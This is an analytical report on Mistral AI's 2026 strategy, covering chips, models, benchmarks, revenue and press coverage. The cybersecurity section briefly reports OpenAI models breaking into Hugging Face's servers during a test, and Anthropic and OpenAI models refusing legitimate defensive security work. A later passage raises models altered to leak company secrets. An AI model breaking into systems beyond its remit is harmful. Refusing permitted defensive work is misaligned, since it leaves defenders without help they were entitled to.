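### Dependence on Nvidia

Nvidia supplies every AI chip that Mistral has announced for its own data centres, from the GB200s at Bruyères to the Vera Rubins on order. Lacroix acknowledged at Fortune's conference in June that "today, there is no equivalent in Europe." Nvidia is also a shareholder in Mistral and its partner at Fouju.

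This dependence differs from relying on an American model over the internet. Chips that Mistral has already installed would keep working if the US tightened its export rules, so customers wouldn't lose their service overnight. Mistral would be hurt later, when it needed replacements or wanted to grow. It has 54 MW in operation or close to it and has promised 1 GW for 2030, so it still has to buy almost 95 per cent of that capacity.

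La Clé Publique argues that a country can be sovereign if it keeps enough capacity and alternatives to have a choice, even if it doesn't make every transistor itself. This is a sensible standard, and Mistral has made real progress towards it. It can choose between building owners and between countries, and it no longer has to rent all its computing from American clouds. But it has no European chip to choose. Switching to another American designer might get Mistral better prices, but wouldn't free it from American export rules.

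Mensch told reporters around the summit that Mistral was exploring designing its own chips, according to Patience, who cited CNBC. Eleven days later, Lacroix told the Fortune audience that it was a bit too early for a three-year-old company to start thinking about that. He added that if a European company designed a great chip for transformers, the type of model Mistral builds, Mistral would probably use it.

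The two founders may have meant different things, since a company can study an idea long before it hires a design team. But Lacroix, as chief technology officer, would probably know about a serious project, and his answer suggests there wasn't one. Patience also advises treating the idea as exploratory, because much richer companies have struggled to get their own inference chips into production quickly.

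Chip design is less closely connected to Mistral's relationship with ASML than it appears, though Patience sees it as a logical extension. ASML makes the machines that print chips, but it doesn't design AI processors or run the factories that produce them. If Mistral designed a chip, it would still need a manufacturer, and the most advanced factories are mainly in Taiwan. Mistral would be somewhat less dependent on Nvidia but would still rely on a supply chain that runs far outside Europe.

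### Mensch's case for buying European

Mensch made the political argument for Mistral's data centres to the French parliamentary inquiry. He warned that without a domestic AI industry, "we will become a vassal state." He expected the next two years to be decisive, because American companies could secure the available electricity and computing before Europeans had organised their demand.

Mensch told the inquiry that each person might need about 1 kilowatt of AI computing within five years. He estimated that this would require an extra 40 GW in France and nearly 400 GW in Europe, at a cost of about €20 trillion. The French figure is more than four times the country's average electricity surplus of 9 GW, yet it is lower than his rule implies, since 1 kilowatt each for more than 65 million people would be over 65 GW. More importantly, the rule assumes that almost everyone will have an AI assistant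 running all the time. Mensch conceded that Mistral's own target of 1 GW would not be enough.

He also argued that importing AI on this scale would create a huge trade deficit, because companies would send abroad a sum equal to about a tenth of Europe's wage bill. His remedy was public procurement. He told the inquiry that the United States and China use government purchases to build up their technology companies, and that Europe has always been afraid to do so.

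There is a good case for this. If governments buy only from the cheapest or most capable supplier today, there may be no European supplier left later. The June suspension gave officials a concrete reason to want one. Large, predictable government orders would also help European companies borrow for data centres, as Microsoft's order may help Mistral.

But Mensch is asking governments to buy products that he sells. About 20 per cent of Mistral's revenue already comes from the public sector. Buying European could also mean paying more or accepting weaker tools, and part of the money would still go to Nvidia. A stronger policy would set requirements that any supplier could meet, such as control of the encryption keys, the ability to run without an outside connection and protection from foreign orders. Mistral would have a good chance of winning such contracts, and it would have to prove its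 own claims to do so.

The Microsoft agreement complicates his warning about scarce supply. European companies can't use the capacity that Microsoft takes, at least until Mistral builds more. But Microsoft's commitment also helps Mistral build sooner, and some of that capacity might not exist without it.

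## Are Mistral's models good enough for the strategy?

Chips in France are of little use to a customer if the model running on them can't do the job. At the time of the summit, Mistral's best model was Medium 3.5, which many developers thought had fallen too far behind its rivals. Large 4, released in October, is much stronger. At its release it roughly matched the best Chinese open-weight models at programming, but it trailed them overall and was far behind the leading closed models, whose weights their developers keep private.

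### Fewer models with more abilities

Lample told the summit audience that Mistral would make fewer models and give each one more abilities. Customers previously had to choose between Pixtral for images, Magistral for reasoning and Devstral for programming. Mistral first combined the three in Small 4, on 16 March (Mistral, 2026), and did the same in its flagship, Medium 3.5, six weeks later.

This suits agents, because one job can require all three abilities. An agent investigating a faulty machine might read a photo of a gauge, work out the likely cause and write a short program to search the logs. With separate models, other software has to pass the work between them, and a company that hosts its own models has to install and test each one. Users of the combined models can also choose how much reasoning they want, so they can get quicker answers to simple questions.

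Medium 3.5 has 128 billion parameters and runs on four GPUs, according to the model database LabIndex. Many companies can afford to host a model of that size.

Mistral kept its small specialised models for narrow jobs that customers repeat many times. Mistral OCR reads scanned documents, and Voxtral works with speech. A company that scans a million invoices a year shouldn't have to pay for a model that can also write code.

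Mistral also plans to base a new generation of specialised models on Large 4. It will probably rely on distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large one's answers. If so, Mistral needs a strong large model even for customers who only use small ones.

### What agents need from a model

Lample's case for small models was mainly about cost, since agents use so many tokens. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, publishes figures that help to check it. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives these results for the current version:

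| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 4, high effort | 26 | $2.06 | 20.0 |
| Large 4, medium effort | 23 | $1.41 | 14.8 |
| Large 4 Preview | 25 | $4.21 | 39.6 |
| Medium 3.5 | 5 | $1.04 | 4.6 |
| Small 4 | 4 | $0.04 | 1.7 |

A company that ran 10,000 of these tasks a month would pay about $400 with Small 4 and $20,600 with Large 4 at high effort. The tasks are hard, so everyday work should cost less with either model. Still, a fifty-fold difference is a strong reason to use Small 4 wherever it is good enough.

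Small 4's score suggests that it seldom is for tasks like these. Agents are also less forgiving of a weak model than chatbots are, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and can't recover from mistakes, its chance of completing *n* steps is:

*P* = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 82 per cent of 20-step tasks, while one that is right 95 per cent of the time finishes only 36 per cent. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the difference is usually smaller, but a model that seems only slightly worse in conversation can be much worse at long jobs. A company would therefore do best to give simple steps to a small model and difficult ones to a large model, and both need to be good.

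Demand for cheap models won't necessarily help Mistral either. In summer 2026 the programmer Simon Willison highlighted a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that cost about three cents per task, while models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much. Mistral's Small 4 is about as cheap as the DeepSeek model, so price alone gives customers little reason to choose it over a Chinese model.

### The complaint that Mistral had fallen behind

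In online discussions after the summit, developers who wanted Mistral to succeed were often the most disappointed. A paying Le Chat user found the difference in quality too big to ignore and worried that Mistral had said so little about new models. Another developer complained that Small 4, with about 120 billion parameters, couldn't compete with Google and Alibaba models a quarter of its size. But someone else found a compressed version of Small 4 about as good as one of those Alibaba models. These are opinions from people who chose to comment, and they tested the models on different work.

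The independent scores mostly support the critics. At its release, Medium 3.5 scored 39 on the Intelligence Index, which LabIndex described as well above the open-weight median of 15. That median is a low bar for a flagship because many open-weight models are small. On the current version of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October, Medium 3.5 scores only 5.

The new version is harder to prepare for. About 60 per cent of its tests are private or have secret answers, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). Developers can tune a model for public tests, or accidentally include the questions in its training data. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points under the new version, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Le Fil IA publishes AI-written articles without human review, but Artificial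 Analysis also gives the Large 4 preview 25 points. The new version also contains different tasks, which may explain some of the lost points.

### Large 4

Lample had promised a larger model for the summer. Mistral released a preview on 6 October, about two weeks after summer ended, and the weights on 29 October. The delay was short for a model of this size, but Mistral spent more than four months selling its full stack with Medium 3.5 as its best model.

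Mistral gives Large 4's exact size as 1.05 trillion parameters. The model uses only 49 billion of them for each token because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few at a time. Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that each token passes through 4 of 128 experts, plus one that handles every token. Medium 3.5 uses all 128 billion of its parameters for each token, so Large 4 needs less computation per token. But Large 4 takes up about eight times as much memory at the same precision, so a company that hosts Medium 3.5 on four GPUs would have to buy many more to upgrade.

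Large 4 accepts text and images but produces only text. It can take in a million tokens at once, about four times as many as Medium 3.5.

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own data centres. Training took about two months (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said the cluster used 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use" (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Competitors don't publish comparable figures, so it is hard to say how much more efficient Mistral is. But Large 4 shows that owning chips has helped Mistral make a better model, which is part of the case for the full stack.

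Large 4's licence is stricter than Small 4's Apache 2.0 licence. Companies can download Large 4, modify it and use it commercially, but they need a separate agreement with Mistral to offer it to others as a service. The restriction makes sense for a company that wants to earn money from hosting, because a larger cloud provider could otherwise sell access to Large 4 and pay Mistral nothing. The restriction also means that Large 4 isn't open source in the strict sense, as Maier points out.

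### How Large 4 compares with its rivals

The Mistral Large 4 preview scored 38 on the old version of the Intelligence Index. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that this put it behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, but ahead of every model from outside the United States and China. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported that it ranked 64th of 225 models (*Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分*, 2026).

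Large 4's score of 38 isn't directly comparable with the 39 that Medium 3.5 had in April, because the index changed in between. On the current version, Large 4 has 26 points and Medium 3.5 has 5. Large 4 came tenth of 23 models in the comparison that Maier used in November, and he called it "mid-pack". Claude Opus 5.5 has more than twice as many points as Large 4.

Large 4 does better in programming, its main selling point. These are the percentages that Mistral published with the weights:

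| Test | Large 4 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (quality of code changes) | 19.7 | 17.8 | 17.3 | 19.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in the command line) | 41 | 40 | 21 | 31 |
| Cyber Index (finding and fixing security flaws) | 51 | 36 | 41 | 57 |

Among open models, Large 4 leads both coding tests, but by less than half a point on FrontierCode and one point on Terminal-Bench. Mistral calls its model "effectively tied" with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on a broader coding index from Artificial Analysis. Nolan instead reports a narrow lead on that index and a tie on Terminal-Bench. A customer is unlikely to notice differences this small. Closed models are well ahead, with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scoring 60.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench.

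Mistral's comparisons also depend on each model's harness. For the preview, Mistral published a chart that put Large 4 narrowly ahead of GLM-5.3 on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks. Franzen found that the rivals' figures mostly came from public sources, but that the test's live leaderboard, which uses the best published set-up for each model, showed different results.

Mistral and the company Surge had human graders compare code from different models in blind tests. The graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 on 64 per cent of prompts, but they preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78 per cent.

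LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called cost the preview's biggest flaw, and Nolan reports that each task cost more than four times as much as with open models of similar ability. By the full release, the cost per task had fallen by half. If competitors' costs stayed the same, Large 4 would still be about twice as expensive as those models. Some of the saving comes from shorter answers, since Mistral says the model now uses 47 per cent fewer tokens per coding task than GLM-5.3. Some may also come from a price cut, since Mistral's documentation shows a price of $0.68 per million input tokens next to a figure of $1.36.

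By December, Large 4 faced stronger competition. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind closed models. Large 4 scores well below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its delay must be longer. Raschka put Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind. In October, Mistral said Large 4 was far better than any open-weight model from the United States or Europe, but the company would now have to show that Large 4 still beats Ergo.

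### The cybersecurity claim

Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". But in Mistral's own results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored six points higher than Large 4 on the Cyber Index, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored five points higher.

Large 4 has the top score, 82 per cent, on one part of that index, in which a model reproduces a real security flaw and then repairs it. But Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so Maier treats the result as partly a measure of what each company lets its models do.

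Refusals are a problem for people defending a network, though. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai. This supports Mistral's argument that defenders need open models, but also shows that they can already get one from another company.

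The ranking depends heavily on the test. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index. GLM-5.3 is 15 points behind Large 4 on the Artificial Analysis index. A security team should test both models on its own systems before relying on either ranking.

### Whether large companies need the best model

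Some developers who discussed the summit thought the complaints missed the point, because a company like Airbus cares more about support, predictable behaviour, legal compliance and engineers who will help it adapt the model than about a few points on a benchmark. Stock made a similar argument in October, saying that "business continuity" was the most common request from customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries. These customers had learned from the June suspension of two Anthropic models, which lasted nearly three weeks, that they could lose access to a closed model.

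Downloading a model also protects a company when the model's maker replaces it. Mistral (2025) released Large 3 in December 2025 and deprecated it on 31 October 2026, telling developers to use Large 4 for new projects. A bank that had spent months testing Large 3 for a particular job could keep running it on its own machines.

This answer works well for much of what Mistral sells. BNP Paribas needed a model that could find missing items in a client's file, and EDF needs one that can search old technical reports. Once a model does such a job reliably, a better one adds little, and fitting the model to the company's records matters more.

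It works less well for Vibe, where employees give an agent long and varied jobs. A programmer who has used Claude will notice if Vibe needs help more often, and every failed task wastes tokens and time. The continuity argument also applies to any open-weight model, including the Chinese ones. Mistral's advantage over other open-weight models is the service it offers with the model, under a contract with a European company, and customers have to decide how much extra that is worth.

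### Selling other companies' models

Mistral has also offered customers Chinese models since August 2026. It started with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and has since added GLM-5.3, which it names as Large 4's closest rival in coding.

Mistral presents this as a service to customers, who want to use different models for different work without sending their data to a different place for each. The other developers' models run on Mistral's infrastructure, with the same choice of region and service guarantees as its own models, so a European company can use GLM without sending its data to Z.ai in China. Matan Grinberg, who runs the coding company Factory, welcomed the arrangement because it makes rules on where data must stay easier to meet.

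A less flattering explanation is that Mistral was becoming a cloud company because its models couldn't attract enough customers on their own. The timing fits, since in August its best model was still Medium 3.5, and a customer who wanted a top open-weight model had to get one from another developer. If Mistral hadn't offered GLM, it could have lost that customer's computing work too.

Companies can make good money hosting open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the hosting company Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. They also describe a fear in the industry that good models will become so common that nobody can charge much for them. That would hurt Mistral as a developer but help it as a host, since cheap models encourage people to use more computing. Offering GLM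 is a sensible way to prepare for this.

Selling GLM does make Mistral's warnings about Chinese models awkward. Stock questioned whether companies could trust these models, saying that they might come under export controls and that someone could alter one to leak a company's secrets. But he also told Nolan that once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access", which applies to GLM as much as to Large 4. Export controls could only keep customers from getting later versions. The risk of hidden behaviour is more serious, especially for an agent with internet access, and hosting the model in France doesn't remove it. Mistral could reduce that risk by restricting what the agent can connect to, but it would have to explain to customers why it sells a model that its own vice president of science advises them to be wary of.

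Mistral sells access to Z.ai's models, but other companies must ask Mistral for a licence to sell access to Large 4.

Mistral kept GLM on its platform after Large 4 came out, so it evidently didn't add GLM just to fill a gap. But it still competes on models, which it wouldn't need to do if it only wanted to rent out chips. Lample's science team has grown from three researchers to about 300, and he told Franzen that even larger models would follow.

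## Do Mistral's sales and funding match its plans?

Larger models and more data centres cost money, and Mistral probably spends far more than it earns. At the summit it set a 2026 revenue target of €1 billion, about five times its estimated 2025 revenue of €200 million. By September its finance chief was forecasting a smaller sum, though the two figures sound almost the same.

### Revenue and recurring revenue

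Revenue is what a company earns over a period. Annual recurring revenue is what its current subscriptions and contracts would bring in over a full year. For a fast-growing company, annual recurring revenue is much larger than revenue because it includes a full year of payments from even the newest customers.

Suppose a company's yearly rate climbs evenly from €400 million at the start of January to €1 billion at the end of December. It earns about €35 million in January and €80 million in December, and its revenue for the year is the average of the first and last rates:

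(€400 million + €1,000 million) ÷ 2 = €700 million

The company can truthfully announce €1 billion of recurring revenue in December, though it has earned only €700 million during the year. If the rate had stayed at €400 million until the end of June and then climbed to €1 billion, revenue would have been €550 million.

Mistral's one-billion figure has been reported both as revenue and as recurring revenue. According to Maddyness, Mensch said in Davos in January 2026 that "revenue" should exceed one billion by the end of the year. Maddyness also puts Mistral's recurring revenue in September 2025 at €300 million. VentureBeat (2026) mentions both a March claim of $1 billion in recurring revenue and the summit target of €1 billion in revenue, but doesn't compare them. Berthelot and Mackenzie, who reported Mensch's interview with Bloomberg on the day of the summit, also describe the target as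 revenue for 2026.

Mistral's latest revenue forecast is from 8 September, when Johan Bergqvist, its chief financial officer, told Reuters that annual recurring revenue should reach $1 billion by December (Landauro and Howcroft, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). Mensch told CNBC that he expected to beat that figure if current trends continued, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026).

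At the exchange rate Reuters used, $1 billion is only €860 million, and it is the annual revenue rate Mistral aims to reach by December, not its total for the year. In February, Mensch told the Financial Times that the run rate was "north of $400m", up from $20 million a year earlier, as Sharecast News (2026) reported. A run rate scales up a recent month or quarter, so it can include one-off payments, but it is good enough for a rough estimate. If the rate climbs evenly from $400 million to $1 billion, Mistral would take in about $700 million in 2026, or €600 million.

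That would be three times its 2025 revenue, but 40 per cent short of the summit target. To earn €1 billion in 2026, Mistral would have to end the year at an annualised rate of about $1.9 billion, almost twice what Bergqvist forecast.

Mistral may not have lowered its target, though. Sixteen days before the summit, Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry that the company was aiming for 1 billion in revenue "by the end of the year", according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). That wording fits an annual rate reached in December better than a twelve-month total, so he may well have meant recurring revenue. Bergqvist's figure is safer to use because he named the measure.

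The same method supports the estimate for 2025. If the annual revenue rate climbed evenly from $20 million to $400 million, revenue for the year would be $210 million, or about €180 million. Actual revenue was probably a little higher, because the rate had reached €300 million by September.

### Where the money comes from

Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral charges in two main ways. Customers who use models on Mistral's machines pay by the token, for example €1 per million tokens they send and €3 per million the model produces. Customers who run the software on their own hardware pay for a licence and for services to adapt the software to their business.

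At those prices, an agent task that reads 200,000 tokens earns Mistral about 20 cents, excluding what it charges for the answer. Mistral would need five million such tasks to earn €1 million, which helps explain why it seeks long contracts with large organisations. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral's consumer business wasn't significant.

About 30 per cent of sales come from France and 75 per cent from Europe as a whole. Bergqvist said growth was particularly strong in Asia and North America. Sales outside Europe matter for the sovereignty argument because they suggest that some customers there also want an alternative to American suppliers.

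Mistral has more than 125 customers, according to Reuters. If they account for all of the expected $1 billion in recurring revenue, each pays an average of about $8 million a year. That average is possible, since CMA CGM pays about €20 million a year under its five-year, €100 million agreement, but it implies that Mistral depends on some very large contracts.

### The Caisse des Dépôts contract

Few of Mistral's contracts have a public price. The amounts for EDF, BMW and Airbus are secret, so ActuIA used the Caisse des Dépôts framework, which has a ceiling of €140 million, as the main benchmark for Mistral's sales in France. But the framework is a poor guide to Mistral's income because another company won it.

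BOAMP's *Avis d'attribution de marché* (2026), the award notice in France's official bulletin of public contracts, names a partnership between the consultancy Sopra Steria and the IT supplier Computacenter as the winner. They beat seven other bids for AI services and three for computing. Caisse des Dépôts pays the partnership, which presumably pays Mistral for whatever the Caisse des Dépôts group orders from it. Nobody has published Mistral's share.

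Sopra Steria (2026) announced the contract in February, describing a "comprehensive catalogue" of AI products, computing and expert help without mentioning Mistral. Mistral's part became public on 4 May, when Caisse des Dépôts (2026) said its group would start with nearly 40,000 licences and could reach 100,000 users. The buyers include La Poste, La Banque Postale, the insurer CNP Assurances and the state investment bank Bpifrance.

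The €140 million is also only a maximum, made up of €80 million for AI services and €60 million for computing. There is no minimum, and the award notice estimates the contract's value at €70 million. The contract lasts two years, with two possible one-year extensions.

At Vibe's Team price of €24.99 a month, 40,000 licences would bring in about €12 million a year. Licences for 100,000 users would bring in about €30 million a year, or €120 million over four years, well above the €80 million ceiling for AI services. The group therefore probably has a discount, expects to add users slowly, or both.

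Even if Mistral received all €140 million over four years, it would get €35 million a year. Adding CMA CGM's €20 million brings the annual total to €55 million, about 5 per cent of the summit target. The two best-known prices are therefore very weak evidence of whether Mistral can reach a billion.

The contract will also make it easier for Mistral to win other customers, since it can show that it already serves a bank, an insurer and the postal service. But Caisse des Dépôts also had a political reason to choose a French supplier. Its director general, Olivier Sichel, said that supporting France's technology companies had become an essential mission and that this support should come through orders, especially public ones.

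### What investors have paid for

Mistral has relied mostly on investors to cover the gap between its income and spending. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for chips, and in September it sold another €3 billion of shares at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral calls this the largest share sale ever by a European technology company.

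Samsung Electronics led the September round with two co-leaders, the investment firm PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund. New investors included Advent, funds managed by BlackRock, and the state of Luxembourg. Existing shareholders, including ASML, Nvidia, BNP Paribas and Bpifrance, invested again. Microsoft did not take part, although it had agreed in July to spend billions on Mistral's computing.

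Before adding €3 billion in cash, investors valued Mistral at about €18 billion, 54 per cent more than a year earlier. The French Tech Journal says the valuation nearly doubled, but it uses the €21 billion "post-money" figure, which includes the new cash. If Bergqvist's forecast holds, recurring revenue grew faster than the valuation over roughly the same period, so investors paid less for each euro of expected sales than in 2025.

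Several investors are also customers. ASML and BNP Paribas use Mistral's models, Luxembourg works with it on public services, and Bpifrance can buy its products through the Caisse des Dépôts framework. Samsung plans to use Mistral's AI to improve its chip manufacturing. These customers know the product well, so their willingness to invest is a good sign. But they also gain when Mistral reports higher sales, and Mistral hasn't said how much of its revenue comes from its shareholders.

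Mistral said it would use the new money mainly to expand its research, including the computing it needs to train models, but also to pay for infrastructure and sell in more countries. The emphasis on research addressed a concern from August, when Mistral announced new data centres mainly for inference and some observers feared it was giving up on building leading models.

Mensch told the Financial Times that the round would give Mistral computing power "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have". Those labs are a more realistic comparison for Mistral than OpenAI is, because they train strong models on much smaller budgets. The funding came a month before Large 4, so that model isn't a test of what Mistral can do with the money.

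### OpenAI and Anthropic

The American companies are far larger than Mistral in both revenue and valuation. The revenue estimates below come from *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, and the valuations come from Reuters.

| | Mistral | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue rate | $400 million (January 2026) | $20 billion (2025) | $14 billion (February 2026) |
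| Valuation in September 2026 | $24 billion | $852 billion | $965 billion |

OpenAI's revenue has risen since. It earned about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a report by The Information that Berthelot and Mackenzie cite. At that pace OpenAI needed about 16 days to earn $1 billion, the amount Mistral hopes its contracts will be worth in a year.

Mistral's revenue rate had grown about twentyfold in a year, while Anthropic's had grown roughly ninefold. But growing twentyfold is easier from $20 million than from $1 billion. If Bergqvist is right, Mistral's rate will grow about two and a half times during 2026.

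The difference in available cash matters at least as much, because cash limits what each company can build. Anthropic raised around $100 billion between January and early September 2026, according to The French Tech Journal, almost 30 times Mistral's record round.

### Can Mistral afford what it plans?

Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026, more than the roughly €600 million it is likely to earn. He also expects capital spending of about €10 billion over the next few years, mostly on data centres. The September round could pay for three years of research at the current rate or three quarters of the €4 billion data-centre programme, but not both.

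Mensch plans to use revenue from the data centres to help pay for the research. He estimated that a gigawatt of capacity costs about $10 billion a year over five years and can bring in $20 billion a year, a gross margin of 50 per cent.

On these figures, a data centre covers its costs once customers use half of its capacity. Mistral would need to sell the full output of about 116 MW to pay for €1 billion of research out of profit. This is more than twice the 54 MW at Bruyères and Les Ulis, part of which Mistral needs to train its own models.

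The estimate is probably generous to Mistral. Mensch said the margin depended on running the business well at roughly gigawatt scale, and Mistral is far below that scale. Mistral may also earn less when a customer such as Microsoft rents the chips without buying its models. However, software licences can earn a profit without using Mistral's data centres.

These numbers support VentureBeat's worry that the full stack would stretch Mistral too thin. Mensch defended adding layers, telling the inquiry that a small company should start with AI, where margins are high, and later use some of the profits to add basic cloud services such as storage and databases. He argued that a company that starts with those cheap services needs huge sales to survive. The argument makes sense, but Mistral is already adding layers and funding much of the work with investors' money rather than profits.

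A more favourable reading is that Mistral builds only as fast as customers commit. Mensch told the inquiry that many private companies sign up for five or seven years, and Mistral has since sold computing in advance. If customers commit to half of a planned site for five years at his prices, their payments would cover its cost even if no one else used it.

Mistral also cannot afford to build a gigawatt of capacity ahead of demand, because it would cost $50 billion, about twice what investors think the company is worth. Mensch said the Americans would be better able to invest before demand appears, and that Mistral would like to be more aggressive but needs to know how much customers will buy.

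The favourable reading works for data centres but not for models. Mistral can wait for orders before it buys another thousand chips, but it had to pay researchers and train Large 4 before any customer could judge the result. It can also rent an unused chip to another customer, which it can't do with a model that disappoints. Research is therefore the riskier part of the plan, and it needs funding from investors who can afford to lose their money.

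### Takeover rumours and a stock market listing

Mistral's need for money has led to speculation that a richer company would buy it. In January 2025, amid rumours of a takeover by a competitor, Mensch said Mistral was "not for sale". Asked about a stock market listing, he replied, "Of course that's the plan" (Fortune (2025)). Two months later, according to Sifted, he said a listing was the natural path "at some point" for a company that wanted to stay independent, but Mistral wasn't pursuing one yet.

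Mistral's position on a listing had barely changed by September 2026. Bergqvist called it an option but said the timing was "still up in the air" and that Mistral wasn't discussing it. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to list that year.

The €3 billion gives Mistral time to wait and makes selling the company less urgent. That matters to customers who chose Mistral for its independence, because an American buyer could bring Mistral's models and data centres under American jurisdiction. A customer halfway through a five-year contract might then find it hard to leave.

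A stock market listing would keep Mistral independent of any single buyer, but its new shareholders might have less patience with research that loses money. It would also require Mistral to publish audited accounts, which would show its annual revenue and costs.

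## How did press coverage judge the shift?

After the summit, most journalists and analysts thought Mistral had a clearer plan than before but doubted that it could carry it out. Mistral had no published accounts, so they judged it largely by what the company and its customers told them. Their verdicts differed less than they seemed to, because some writers assessed the plan, while others assessed the contracts behind it or Europe's chances against the United States. By December, Large 4 had eased the worry that Mistral was giving up on models, but customers had published few results.

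### A clearer story

Patience gave one of the most favourable professional verdicts in his note for the Futurum Group, published the day after the summit. He called the announcements Mistral's "most coherent platform narrative" so far. The three main parts were an agent for employees, an offer for manufacturers, and data centres to run both. None of them surprised him, but he liked how they fitted together. He also approved of the bet on industrial engineering, because he thought Mistral was unlikely to win a race for the best general-purpose model.

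Van Gilst, the developer who published notes on the day, came to a similar view. He thought Mistral might not win the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He believed it wanted instead to be the supplier European companies choose for the full stack. But he was disappointed to hear so little about new models and technical advances.

Amira Soltani, a sales director at Zayo Europe, which sells network connections, found the day less clear. She had hoped to learn more about the technology. The speakers talked about computing and services, she told Business Insider, but "we really don't understand how it works". She called the day "much more marketing". Her criticism may apply mainly to the sessions for executives, since the programme had a separate stage for engineers. It also doesn't contradict Patience, who was asking whether the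 products made sense together rather than how they worked.

A coherent story is also weak evidence about a company, because the company writes it. Patience recognised this and called execution "a separate question".

Press coverage could also make Mistral's stack sound more complete than it was. French Tech Journal's *MistralMania* described an "audacious new ambition" to become Europe's first true full-stack AI giant, and listed chips first among the parts of the planned stack. But Mistral buys its chips from Nvidia, and Mensch had told reporters only that the company was exploring a design of its own.

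### How new it was

French Tech Journal called the ambition new, while ActuIA saw an acceleration of what Mistral was already doing. Coverage from February 2025, when the French government held its AI Action Summit in Paris, supports ActuIA. *Mistral AI the superstar of the AI Action Summit in Paris*, in the German financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung, summed up the company's week as "A partnership here, a partnership there, plus a data centre and a cat", the cat being its assistant, Le Chat. That description would almost fit the 2026 summit at the Louvre, though the partners were different and the assistant had a new name.

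Politicians were also promoting Mistral by then. During the 2025 summit, President Emmanuel Macron told television viewers to download Le Chat instead of ChatGPT, according to the article that Kowatek reposted.

In September 2026 FW.MEDIA again presented the change as news, writing that Mistral had kept its name but changed its business. This was the third time in about a year and a half that the French press had reported Mistral's transformation. Each report had some basis, since Mistral added business customers in 2025, put its products under one strategy in May 2026 and raised money for infrastructure in September. Because the change was gradual, "acceleration" describes it better than dating it to a single day.

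ActuIA also said the industrial strategy was not unique to Mistral. In the same month as the summit, Anthropic announced a partnership with Hitachi that covers about 290,000 employees of the Japanese group and includes work on energy, transport and industry. ActuIA thought the two companies approached large industrial customers in much the same way, except that Anthropic emphasised productivity and Mistral emphasised sovereignty.

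VentureBeat came close to the opposite conclusion, writing that no American rival was willing or able to combine open-weight models, its own infrastructure, on-premises deployment, physics simulation and deep customisation for each industry. Most companies would look unusual if judged on a combination of five features, and physics simulation is the one that most distinguishes Mistral. But the first projects at Airbus, EDF and CMA CGM mainly involve documents and routine questions, which Anthropic's models can also handle. ActuIA's comparison therefore fits much of what Mistral was selling in 2026, while VentureBeat's fits what Mistral hoped to sell once its physics models were ready.

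### What the customers had proved

ActuIA wrote that signing EDF, BMW and Airbus showed Mistral could convince demanding, regulated companies, though none of the announcements disclosed how much they would pay. It said the real test would be whether Mistral could turn these deals into recurring revenue and measurable deployments. Bloomberg's Berthelot and Mackenzie also noted that Airbus and BMW had not disclosed financial terms.

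Patience was more confident. He wrote of the work with Airbus, BMW and ASML that "these are not small pilots," and pointed out that manufacturers spend heavily on simulation and have large amounts of sensitive data. That is a good reason to think the problem is large, but it is little evidence of how large the contracts are. Less than four weeks later, Guillaume Faury of Airbus was still reporting no productivity gains.

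Patience also cited a Futurum survey of 838 AI decision-makers, in which manufacturers ranked data control and security among their main concerns. The survey suggests there is demand for what Mistral sells, but only customers' results can show whether its products meet that demand.

BNP Paribas appeared in most of the longer accounts. VentureBeat reported the bank's figures on incomplete client files, van Gilst wrote about its checks in Belgium, and Business Insider interviewed Charles Holive, chief AI officer of the bank's corporate and institutional division. The case is a good one, but all three examples come from a single customer.

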